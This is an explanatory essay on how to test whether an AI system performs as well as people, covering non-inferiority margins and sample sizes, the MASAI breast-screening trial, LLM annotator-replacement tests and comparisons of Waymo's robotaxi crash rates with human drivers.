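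At least one of the later incidents had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by US accident investigators, describes a Waymo car that correctly stopped for a bus in Austin on January 12. The car prompted a remote agent to confirm whether the bus had active signals, the agent wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Human drivers in five other vehicles had made the same error, passing the bus within moments of one another, though they shared no software.

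If no fix is ready, the company can switch the faulty function off. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on a fault that could send cars into closed construction zones, according to a 2026 recall notice from NHTSA. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company stopped using freeways across the United States in November 2026 after California banned it from them. A robotaxi passenger can usually find another way home, but a health service that has dismissed its clerks can't switch off its AI so easily, because nobody would be left to sort 10,000 messages.

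The ability to change every copy at once also creates the risk, since an update introduced the school-bus fault. The usual precaution is to release each version in stages. If the health service gave a new version only 1.5% of its messages at first, even a version that missorted all of them would cause 150 errors a day. The old version would add about 99, and the service could still repair them all. But a correction released in the same way would at first leave 98.5% of messages with the faulty version, so the service has to decide beforehand which faults are bad enough to correct in every copy at once.

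## The margin, the sample size and the statistical test

The health service needs a test that a worse system would probably fail before it gives a new AI any of its messages, whether 1.5% or all of them. Microsoft's 2018 standard for translation, which was no statistically significant difference from people, doesn't meet that requirement. A difference is usually called significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time.

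Suppose the staff missort 2% of messages and a new AI missorts 4%. If each sorts 200 randomly chosen messages, the staff will make about four errors and the AI about eight, a gap that chance could easily explain. A test of this size would show no significant difference roughly four times in five, even though the AI's error rate is twice the staff's. With 2,000 messages each, it would show a significant difference about 96% of the time.

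### How a non-inferiority test works

Medical researchers face the same problem when a new drug is cheaper or easier to take than the standard one but probably no more effective. They use non-inferiority trials, which Fleming (2007) describes as designed to rule out that the new treatment is "unacceptably worse" than the standard. The test has three steps:

1. Choose the margin, the largest shortfall that still counts as matching, before anyone sees the results.
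2. Measure both sides and calculate a 95% confidence interval for the difference between them.
3. Compare the unfavourable end of the interval with the margin. The AI passes only if the whole interval lies on the acceptable side.

Suppose the service will accept an AI whose miss rate on urgent messages is at most 2 percentage points higher than the staff's. In a test with 400 urgent messages each, the staff miss 16 (4%) and the AI misses 18 (4.5%). The interval for the difference runs from 2.3 points better than the staff to 3.3 points worse, so the AI fails. With 2,000 messages each and the same error rates, the interval runs from about 0.8 points better to 1.8 points worse, and the AI passes. The difference is not statistically significant in either test, but only the larger test rules out a shortfall of 2 points.

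The same interval can answer other questions. EMA's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft from the European Medicines Agency, distinguishes three claims. Superiority means that the whole interval is better than zero difference, and equivalence means that it lies within the margin in both directions. With a margin of 2 points, the results could look like this:

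| 95% interval for the AI's miss rate minus the staff's, in points | Superior | Non-inferior | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3.0 to −1.0 | yes | yes | no |
| −0.8 to 1.8 | no | yes | yes |
| 0.4 to 1.6 | no | yes | yes |
| −2.3 to 3.3 | no | no | no |

In the third row, the AI is significantly worse than the staff and still passes, because the test has shown that the shortfall is real but smaller than the margin. In the first row, the AI fails the equivalence test because it may be more than 2 points better. An equivalence test suits a copy of an existing medicine, which ought to have the same effect as the original, but few hospitals would reject an AI because it missed fewer urgent messages than the staff.

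With a 95% interval, an AI whose true shortfall is as large as the margin has a 2.5% chance of passing. That holds only if the test can detect a difference when there is one, which EMA calls assay sensitivity. If half the test messages are so easy that nobody gets them wrong, a true shortfall of 3 points shrinks to 1.5 and falls within the margin. A careless test therefore makes non-inferiority easier to show, even though it makes superiority harder. Drug researchers can check for this problem by including a placebo group, which the standard treatment should clearly beat. A tester could similarly include a sorter known to be worse than the staff, such as an old version of the AI, and discard the test if it doesn't show that difference.

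### Justifying the margin

If 500 urgent messages arrive each day and the staff miss 20 of them, a margin of 2 percentage points allows the AI to miss up to 30, and someone has to be able to justify the 10 extra misses.

The EMA advises drug companies to justify a margin by what the loss would mean for patients, using earlier trials and the views of specialists or patient representatives. The margin should be smaller than the smallest difference that patients would consider important. It also has a statistical limit, because the new treatment has to be better than a placebo. If earlier trials showed that the standard drug beats a placebo by 10 to 16 points, a margin of 4 preserves at least 60% of its benefit. For the health service, the equivalent of a placebo might be doctors answering messages in the order they arrive, and a wide enough margin would pass an AI that did no better than that.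 Preserving most of the benefit isn't enough to justify a margin, because when the standard treatment is very effective, even a modest fraction of its benefit may be too much to lose.

Cost pushes developers towards wide margins. If the AI is exactly as good as the staff and both have an error rate of p, the number of cases each side needs for an 80% chance of passing is about:

n = 7.85 × 2p(1 − p) / δ²

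At a miss rate of 4%, a margin of 2 points requires about 1,500 urgent messages for each side, and a margin of 1 point requires about 6,000, because halving the margin quadruples the sample size. The EMA considers it bad practice to respond to this requirement by choosing an "arbitrary achievable margin". If no affordable trial could rule out an important loss, the company should admit that it can't show what it wanted to.

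Developers may also argue for a wider margin because their AI is faster or cheaper. EMA rejects this argument for medicines at the planning stage. A company can demonstrate such advantages separately, and the regulator can weigh them against a loss of effectiveness at the end. This rule seems even more useful for AI. AI is nearly always cheaper than the people it would replace, so accepting the argument would widen almost every margin.

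Even with good rules, setting the margin takes judgement. Phillips's slides for a conference session on trial methods list the criticism that the margin in a non-inferiority trial is "essentially arbitrary" and in practice the largest loss that funders, reviewers and regulators will accept, which is a fair description of many margins.

### When each approval sets the next standard

Small losses can add up across approvals of different systems, just as they can across updates to one AI. Drug researchers call this biocreep. If each new system is allowed to make up to 20% more errors than its predecessor, five approvals in a row could multiply the error rate by about 2.5.

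That is the worst case, and a system right at the margin rarely passes. But in a test that gives an equally good system an 80% chance of passing, a system that is worse by half the margin passes about 29% of the time. If ten developers submit such systems, about three will pass, and one of them may become the standard for the next round. If each new standard were worse than the last by half the margin, the error rate would rise by about 60% after five rounds.

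The remedy, as with updates, is to keep comparing new systems with the original human baseline. That baseline can go out of date. EMA similarly cautions that a margin based on old trials may no longer be suitable if the standard treatment now performs differently.

### The MASAI breast-screening trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, shows how much work a non-inferiority claim can take. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes the alternative that MASAI tested. An AI system called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists saw the score, and the AI also marked suspicious areas on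 mammograms scored 8 or higher.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. These cancers generally have a worse prognosis than those found at screening. Their rate is also a better measure than the number of cancers detected, since a system can raise that number by finding growths that would never have harmed anyone.

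*Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), the trial's registry entry, defines success as at most 20% more interval cancers in the AI group than in the control group. Lång and colleagues chose this margin by weighing interval cancers against the radiologists' workload, a kind of trade-off that EMA's later draft rules out for medicines. At the rate eventually found in the control group, 20% is about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women.

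Between April 2021 and December 2022 the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one group or the other. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported the final results in *The Lancet*:

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
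| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group had 0.88 times as many interval cancers as the control group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below the margin of 1.20, so the trial showed non-inferiority. It did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1 and the p-value was 0.41. Hall (2026), in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI*, nevertheless wrote on a radiology news site that the researchers had noted "significant decreases". The significant improvement was in the share of cancers found at screening.

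The trial passed narrowly. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports 53,043 women in the AI group and 52,872 in the control group, so the rates imply about 82 and 93 interval cancers. On a standard approximation, two more in the AI group would have pushed the upper end of the confidence interval past 1.20. Lång and colleagues had expected 100,000 women to give at least an 80% chance of success. But at the control group's rate, a procedure exactly as good as double reading would have had only about a one in four chance of passing, and an 80% chance would have required more than half a million women. The trial passed because the AI group had a lower interval cancer rate than the control group, whether through real improvement or luck.

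A finding of "no significant difference" can also hide an advantage, as an earlier analysis of the trial shows. After 80,033 women had joined, AI-supported reading had found 244 cancers and standard reading 203 (p = 0.052). Lång and colleagues called the detection rates "similar". The full trial found 29% more cancers with AI, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel.

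MASAI's result applies to radiologists working with AI, not to AI alone. At least one radiologist read every mammogram and decided whether to call the woman back. Using the AI cut the number of readings by 44%, and a health system may be tempted to cut more by letting the AI clear women with scores of 1 to 7 by itself. In the earlier analysis, radiologists found only six cancers among the 30,464 women with those scores, or about one in 5,000. Letting the AI clear them would save most of the remaining readings, but it would be a different procedure and would need its own trial.

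The claim also rests on readings at only one Swedish centre, with one make of mammography machine, one version of Transpara and mostly experienced radiologists. Lång and colleagues are keeping the mammograms so they can test newer versions on them. These tests will show whether the new scores are more accurate, but not how radiologists would have responded to those scores.

### Fixed performance goals

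MASAI's interim safety check used a simpler standard, a fixed performance goal that the system has to reach regardless of how well people do on the same cases. The researchers could have stopped the trial if AI-supported reading had found only 3 cancers per 1,000 women, when about 5 was normal.

The FDA used fixed performance goals when it authorised IDx-DR in April 2018. This system examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and decides without a doctor whether to refer the patient. Its developer tested it on 900 people with diabetes in primary care. The goals were to detect 85% of patients with the disease and correctly clear 82.5% of those without it, and the system achieved about 87% and 90%. A specialist reading centre supplied the reference answers, but the study didn't compare the AI's performance with that of a group of doctors, so the result doesn't show that IDx-DR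 matches doctors.

A fixed goal is cheaper to test, leaves no room to choose a weak comparison group and can't slip lower over successive comparisons. It also suits services that would otherwise not exist, such as screening for the many people with diabetes who miss their recommended eye examinations. But a goal of 85% could be well above what doctors achieve on hard cases and well below what they achieve on easy ones. A regulator therefore has to specify the mix of cases along with the goal. If it wants to use the goal to support a parity claim, it also has to compare the goal with human performance on that mix.

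### Severe errors that are too rare to compare

The staff in the sorting example make 5 severe errors in 10,000 messages. To show that an AI makes fewer, a developer could look for a long run without any. If the AI makes severe errors at a rate of p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

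(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Showing that the rate is below 5 in 10,000 takes about 6,000 messages without a severe error. Correlated errors reduce the effective number of cases, so 6,000 messages from a single day wouldn't be enough.

An AI that is only as good as the staff would almost certainly fail this test. It would make three severe errors in 6,000 messages on average and would have only a 5% chance of making none. Even an AI with a fifth of the staff's rate would fail almost half the time. A developer can allow for a few errors by testing more messages:

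| Severe errors found | Messages needed to show a rate below 5 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6,000 |
| 1 | 9,500 |
| 2 | 12,600 |
| 5 | 21,000 |

The developer has to choose a row in advance. If the plan was to stop at 6,000 messages, extending the test to 9,500 after one severe error gives the AI a second chance to pass.

The test can be much smaller if it uses messages on which severe errors are more likely. If severe errors occur only on urgent messages, the staff make 5 severe errors in every 500 urgent messages, a rate of 1%, and 300 urgent messages without a severe error are then enough.

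The staff's own error rate is uncertain too. Five severe errors in one day's 10,000 messages are consistent with a true rate of about 1.6 to 11.7 in 10,000. A developer who treats the 5 as exact is testing against a fixed goal rather than the staff's true rate. The service needs many more days of staff records before it can call the result parity.

### How far a driverless car would have to drive

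The same calculation produced well-known estimates of how much testing driverless cars need. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, reported that a car would have to drive 725,000 miles without a crash to show, with 99% confidence, that it crashes less often than human drivers. For fatal crashes alone, the distance was 300 million miles. A heavy truck would need 2.6 million miles without a crash, because professional drivers on relatively safe freeways crash less often.

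In 2016 the research organisation RAND estimated that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was below the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. This is the 3/n rule again, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million miles is 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Goodall's figure uses a higher confidence level, which replaces the 3 with 4.6, but it is similar because Goodall counted vehicles involved in fatal crashes, which are more common per mile than the deaths RAND counted.

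Larger fleets have made the distance less of an obstacle. At the two million miles a week that Waymo's cars were driving in autumn 2025, 275 million miles would take about two and a half years. But the calculation assumes that the cars' crash risk stays the same, and no company would leave its software unchanged for that long. The fleet must also drive the whole distance without a death, while a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over that distance.

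Developers can get an answer sooner by counting more common events, such as crashes with injuries. To extend the result to deaths, they have to show that fewer injuries also mean fewer deaths, which may not be true if self-driving cars crash in different ways than human drivers do.

### Replacing people who label data

Non-inferiority tests have also reached the everyday work of labelling data. Researchers pay annotators to judge, for example, whether a comment is abusive or how good a summary is, and increasingly use a language model instead. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a way to decide when this is justified. It needs at least three annotators and typically 50 to 100 items, and works as follows:

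1. Set one annotator aside. For each item, check whether the model or that annotator agrees better with the remaining annotators, counting a tie in favour of both.
2. Calculate how often the model does at least as well as the annotator, and how often the annotator does at least as well as the model.
3. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher than the annotator's share minus a margin. If so, the model "wins" against that annotator.
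4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

In an example with 100 messages, the model agrees better with the other nurses on 15, the nurse set aside does so on 20, and they tie on 65. Ties count for both, so the model's share is 80% and the nurse's is 85%. With a margin of 20 points, the model wins despite doing slightly worse than the nurse. With a margin of 10 points it doesn't win, because 100 messages are too few to show statistically that the 5-point gap is smaller than the margin.

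Calderon and colleagues use a margin of 20 points for experts, 15 for skilled annotators and 10 for crowd workers, because the model saves more money when it replaces more expensive people. The test therefore allows the largest shortfall against the best-qualified people. That may be sensible for a researcher on a budget, but a certifier of medical AI should allow the smallest shortfall against experts.

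They tested six models on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed, though sometimes only with particular instructions. On photographs of skin lesions, every model they tested passed when judging colour but struggled with shape (such as whether the border was irregular), a difference that a single verdict on skin lesions would have hidden.

The test measures how well a model agrees with the human annotators, not whether its answers are correct. Calderon and colleagues prove that a model that always gives the annotators' majority answer gets a perfect score on their measure for comparing models, even when the majority is wrong. They also warn that researchers could misuse the test by recruiting weak annotators, and they recommend reporting how well the annotators agree with one another.

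In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) adapted the test for data in which different people label different items. Their version replaces one human label per item with the model's and checks whether agreement within the group falls by more than a margin. The margin is 10% of the existing disagreement, so it is wider where people agree less. On an agreement scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the margin is 0.01 when people score 0.9 and 0.08 when they score 0.2. If people barely agree, even a model that answers at random can pass, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2.

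They tried 18 models on 20 datasets. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with one standard prompting method, and in 95 with the best prompting for each. One dataset, made up of pictures of objects, had independent correct answers. On that dataset, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is encouraging evidence that the test works when people are mostly right, as they were on 94% of those pictures.

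Omar and colleagues found that about 100 items are often enough. That number is plausible for measuring overall agreement but far too small for finding rare, serious mistakes. By the 3/n rule, if an AI makes no severe errors on 100 items, its severe error rate is probably below 3%, but that limit is still 60 times the rate of the health service's staff.

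## Comparing a robotaxi fleet's crash record with human drivers

A hundred test items reveal little about rare errors, but a robotaxi fleet drives far enough to produce them in useful numbers. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes the fleet's crash rates beside a human baseline, the rate it would expect from human drivers in the same places:

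| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human baseline, per million miles | Waymo's crashes | Crashes expected from people | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | −82% |

The crash counts follow from Waymo's percentages and overlap, because a crash with a serious injury is also a crash with an injury. Waymo also publishes its mileage and a list of the crashes, so outsiders can redo the calculation. But the human figures depend on several choices, some of which change the result substantially.

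### Which drivers and which roads

The comparison group is everyone who drives a passenger vehicle in the areas where Waymo operates, including people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Waymo says it wants to measure its effect on the status quo, which is reasonable if its cars replace average drivers. But a robotaxi mostly does the work of a taxi or Uber driver, who is usually sober. Waymo says no public data give crash rates for these drivers across a wide range of outcomes.

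*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) made an earlier comparison of this kind, using Uber's 2020 reports to a California regulator. In San Francisco, Waymo's driverless cars had fewer crashes per million miles than Uber drivers, while those of Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, had more. The samples were too small to be conclusive for either company.

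We can't calculate a crash rate for sober drivers alone because nobody records how many miles they drive. But suppose impaired drivers account for half of the human injury crashes and almost none of the miles, which is probably an exaggeration. Removing them would halve the baseline to about 1.9 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 64% lower.

Waymo's cars are also newer than the average car. Swiss Re, a reinsurance company, worked with Waymo to compare insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than human-driven cars in general. Compared with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the figures were 86% and 90%, so the cars' age explains little of the difference.

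The comparison leaves out freeways for both Waymo and human drivers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes. Leaving them out is fair because Waymo has driven few freeway miles, but the results therefore don't measure freeway safety. Waymo plans to report freeways separately once it has driven enough miles on them.

### Crashes that nobody reports

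Robotaxi companies have to report every injury crash to the federal regulator, NHTSA, while human drivers often don't report theirs to anyone. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. Police records would then contain 68% of injury crashes, so the correction divides the recorded rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%.

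Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's lead would fall from 82% to 74%. The 32% underreporting estimate is national, and Waymo acknowledges that the true rate may vary by city. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments. People probably fail to report some of those crashes too, so these two comparisons may understate Waymo's lead.

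### Where the cars drive

People crash more often on busy city streets than in quiet suburbs. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles in a city's centre and 2 in its suburbs. If they do 20% of their driving in the centre, their average rate is 2.8. A robotaxi fleet that does 80% of its driving there should be compared with 5.2, the rate human drivers would have with the same mix of streets. Waymo adjusts its human baseline in this way, using crash and mileage figures for small areas of each city.

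The adjustment accounts for the area but not for the time of day, because the human mileage figures are annual averages. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, so if robotaxis do more of their driving at night than people do, the human baseline is too low for them. Quartz (2026) therefore went too far when it described the comparison as one with people "traveling identical routes during the same timeframe".

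The baseline varies far more between cities than Waymo's own rate does:

| City | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |

Waymo's crash rate is furthest below the human baseline in San Francisco because that baseline is more than three times as high as in Phoenix. Waymo's own crash rate is slightly higher in San Francisco than in Phoenix. Measured against Phoenix's baseline, its San Francisco rate would be 66% lower instead of 90% lower. A company could therefore improve its overall percentage just by expanding in cities where people crash often, so a certificate should give the crash rates as well as the percentage.

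### Counting crashes regardless of fault

Waymo counts every crash in which something hits its car or its car hits something, whoever was to blame. Fault is a legal question that often takes months to settle, and a company that judged its own fault could flatter itself. The cost is that the total mixes crashes a better driver would have avoided with crashes that nobody in the car could have prevented. The breakdown by type helps to separate them:

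| Injury crashes by type | Expected from people | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Following on from another collision | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Front of one vehicle into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

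Almost half of the injury crashes that Waymo avoided were at intersections. About half of the injury crashes it still has are front-to-rear, compared with one in six for human drivers. In these Waymo crashes, another driver usually hits the robotaxi from behind, and a robotaxi waiting at a red light can do little to prevent that.

The comparison can also mislead if it counts crashes for human drivers but crashed vehicles for robotaxis. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had a crash after 100 miles. A robotaxi that also crashed after 100 miles would have the same record as each driver, but it would seem twice as dangerous when compared with one crash in 200 miles. Police-reported crashes in the United States involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so Waymo counts crashed vehicles for both human drivers and its own fleet.

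### The insurance institute's study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that car insurers fund, made its own comparison. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, started with 1,692 reports that robotaxi companies had filed with NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. Combining reports of the same crash left 977 incidents. The researchers then removed incidents that happened off public roads, that occurred while a person was driving, or that weren't really crashes, such as a parking-gate arm coming down on a car.

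This left 736 crashes, most of them trivial. The three researchers read the company's description of each one and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They meant to ignore the car's expensive sensors and the company's fame. At least two of the three had to agree, and they discussed the cases where no two did. They judged 159 crashes reportable or possibly reportable, of which 64 involved Waymo cars with no driver. Only Waymo publishes its mileage, so the researchers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo.

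Over 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same four urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, also excluding freeways. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75%.

The result depends heavily on the researchers' judgement, as their own figures show:

| Driverless Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with people's 4.06 |
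|---|---|---|---|
| All that the company had to report | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| Reportable or possibly reportable to the police | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Reportable to the police | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

The first row is unsuitable because it compares scrapes with police-reported crashes. The choice between the other two is less obvious, and Teoh and colleagues used the one less favourable to Waymo.

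Teoh and colleagues also checked their judgements against other fields in the reports. Police had some involvement in 68% of the crashes they had called reportable, 42% of the possible ones and 16% of the rest. They took this as a sign that their count was, if anything, too high. But the percentages imply police involvement in about 180 of the 736 crashes, more than the 159 they counted. If their count for Waymo was too low by the same proportion, Waymo's lead would shrink from 68% to 64%.

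The companies write these descriptions themselves and leave things out. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had a language model apply a similar test to a larger set of reports. In 46% of the crashes where another field named a police agency, the description didn't mention the police and the model classified the crash as not worth reporting. The model's answers also tended to follow the companies' version of events. In 26 crashes, the contact points showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle, but the model identified only seven of them.

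Jang therefore used the contact points to determine who hit whom. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front 0.12 times for every time another vehicle hit them from behind, compared with a ratio of 1 for people. Teoh and colleagues similarly found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front 91% less often than people did. Other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often, but this figure is based on 13 crashes and could be due to chance.

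### What happened in Austin

Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but about 3% higher in Austin. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* put the Austin result in its headline but noted that the sample was small.

The Austin figure comes from two crashes in 555,000 miles, a distance over which human drivers would average 1.9. With one crash instead of two, Waymo's rate would have been 48% lower than the human rate. Two crashes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 87% lower than the human rate to nearly four times as high, so the study shows almost nothing about Austin. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there and reports 84% fewer injury crashes than its human baseline.

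### Why 68% and 82% can both be right

IIHS's 68% covers all crashes that a person would report to the police, most of which injure nobody, while Waymo's 82% covers only crashes with an injury. For injury crashes alone, Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's rate was 81% lower. The studies also cover different periods, since the IIHS data end in 2024, when the fleet had driven less than a fifth of its present total mileage.

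The two studies agree closely on the percentage reduction in injury crashes, but their rates differ widely. Waymo counts 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its cars and 3.77 for human drivers, whereas IIHS counts 0.28 and 1.49. Waymo includes any alleged injury, however slight, and raises the human rate to match. IIHS leaves out minor complaints of pain and uses the police figures unadjusted. These choices change both rates by a similar factor, so the percentage hardly changes. Comparing Waymo's rate from one study with the human rate from the other would give a meaningless result.

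San Francisco is the exception, where Waymo's human baseline is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and IIHS's is about 1.3. The correction for unreported crashes explains only part of this gap. IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland and other nearby places, while Waymo drove mainly in the crowded city itself. The IIHS baseline is therefore probably too low for the streets Waymo used, which would make the 35% an underestimate. It is hard to say how much too low the baseline is, and a certifier would want to see the result under both baselines.

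### The RAVE checklist

*RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) makes 15 recommendations for studies that compare automated vehicles' crash records with people's (RAVE stands for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation). The group behind it included researchers from Waymo, Cruise, IIHS, insurers and universities. Several of the Waymo and IIHS researchers had therefore already agreed on how to make a fair comparison, so their two studies are a little less independent of each other than they look.

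The recommendations cover the quality of the data, the openness of the report and the limits of the conclusions. Researchers should:

- match the two sides on what counts as a crash, where the driving took place and what they count per mile;
- understate the automated system's safety where they can't remove a bias, or show how the result changes under different assumptions;
- describe the exact system and where, when and how it operated;
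- be careful about drawing conclusions on serious crashes from minor ones.

Waymo says its method follows the checklist, which is becoming an international standard. Waymo's record on the second point is mixed. It cautiously leaves serious injuries uncorrected, but its 32% correction for other injuries is a best estimate, and it presents the headline figure without the uncorrected one beside it.

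Waymo pools data from all its software versions since the service began. This gives a large sample, but a new release could be worse than the last without changing the total much. Waymo relies on tests before each release to prevent that. RAVE doesn't set a pass mark or say which drivers to use as the comparison group, so a study can follow every recommendation and still not make the comparison the regulator asked for.

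### A driver who always pays attention

Before release, Waymo tests its system against a more demanding standard than the average human driver. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes this standard, a computer model of a driver who is non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict (NIEON). The model's reaction times and manoeuvres come from data on real drivers, but no group of real drivers performs this well, because everyone sometimes looks away from the road.

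The test works as follows:

1. Engineers collect situations in which another road user does something surprising, such as running a red light. They take these from human crashes, Waymo's own driving and expert knowledge.
2. They run each situation in simulation, once with Waymo's software and once with the NIEON model. The model tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, and the engineers keep the best of the three results.
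3. They group similar situations, for example by type of conflict and type of road user, and compare the risk of collision and serious injury. Waymo's software has to do at least as well as the model in each group, though not in every single situation.

When Waymo tested the benchmark model on reconstructions of real fatal crashes, in the role of the driver who has to react, the model reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%. This benchmark therefore sets Waymo's software a standard well above ordinary driving. Judging results separately for each group of road users also keeps good results with cars from hiding bad results with cyclists.

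The test covers only reactions to other people's mistakes. It wouldn't reveal whether a car drives past a stopped school bus or into a closed construction zone, and Waymo uses other tests for sensor failures. The situations aren't weighted by how often they occur, so the results can't be used to calculate a crash rate. Nobody knows how many miles people drive with full attention, so the public record can't show whether Waymo's cars crash less often than attentive people do. This matters for any law that uses a careful driver as its standard.

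### Objections and replies

One objection is that a robotaxi on its way to a customer has nobody inside to injure. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes, 31 were empty. Jang estimates that this explains about 42% of the difference in how often driverless and human crashes injure someone. That figure applies only to severity once a crash has happened, not to Waymo's whole lead. In the IIHS data, if crashes with empty cars had caused injuries as often as crashes with occupied ones, Waymo's injury rate would have been about 74% lower than human drivers' instead of 81%. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and its rate of crashes with airbag deployments is also lower, by 82%.

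Deaths are harder to assess. Quartz noted analysts' concern about how rare catastrophic crashes are, and Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to publish a separate comparison for deaths. Its data include three crashes with serious injuries, a category that covers deaths, so at most three were fatal. At the human rate in the IIHS study, the fleet would have had about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles. A fleet with that rate would have three or fewer about 15% of the time. Waymo doesn't specify on its page how many of the three were fatal. If none were, the evidence would be much stronger.

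Some critics object to harms that the injury count leaves out. Waymo's cars have killed animals in San Francisco, and eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* reports that a city supervisor asked California lawmakers to let residents vote on whether to allow the cars. A stalled car can also do harm without a collision, as when one delayed an ambulance during the San Francisco blackout. Waymo replies that its figures include any crash in which another vehicle hits a stopped Waymo car, but this doesn't address delayed ambulances. The figures also omit crashes that a Waymo car provokes without contact, for example if it brakes hard and two cars behind it swerve into each other. Police data omit the provoking vehicle too, so the comparison is fair, but neither side's total shows this harm.

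These harms need their own measures, such as minutes of blocked road per million miles, with a human baseline where one exists. Eric Teoh, who led the IIHS study, told Claims Journal (2026) that "there's a lot of ways to measure safety" and that crash rates are a really important one.

Robotaxis could also add traffic, so their effect on total crashes depends on how many human-driven miles they replace. Waymo instead argues that it would have to increase total driving by more than 80% before crashes rose overall, which is the wrong calculation. Human drivers have 5.6 times as many injury crashes per mile as Waymo's cars, so injury crashes fall as long as the cars drive fewer than 5.6 miles, including empty ones, for each human-driven mile they replace. A robotaxi that drives two miles for every human mile it replaces still cuts injury crashes by 64%. If its passengers would otherwise have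 taken the train, it replaces no driving and every mile adds some risk.

Supporters object to the opposite error of demanding perfection. In the Governors Highway Safety Association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the association's head, Jonathan Adkins, complained that people expect automated vehicles to be flawless while accepting a deadly human record. This is a good reply to anyone who treats a single crash as proof of failure, but it doesn't address the complaint about ambulances.

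### The claim that the record supports

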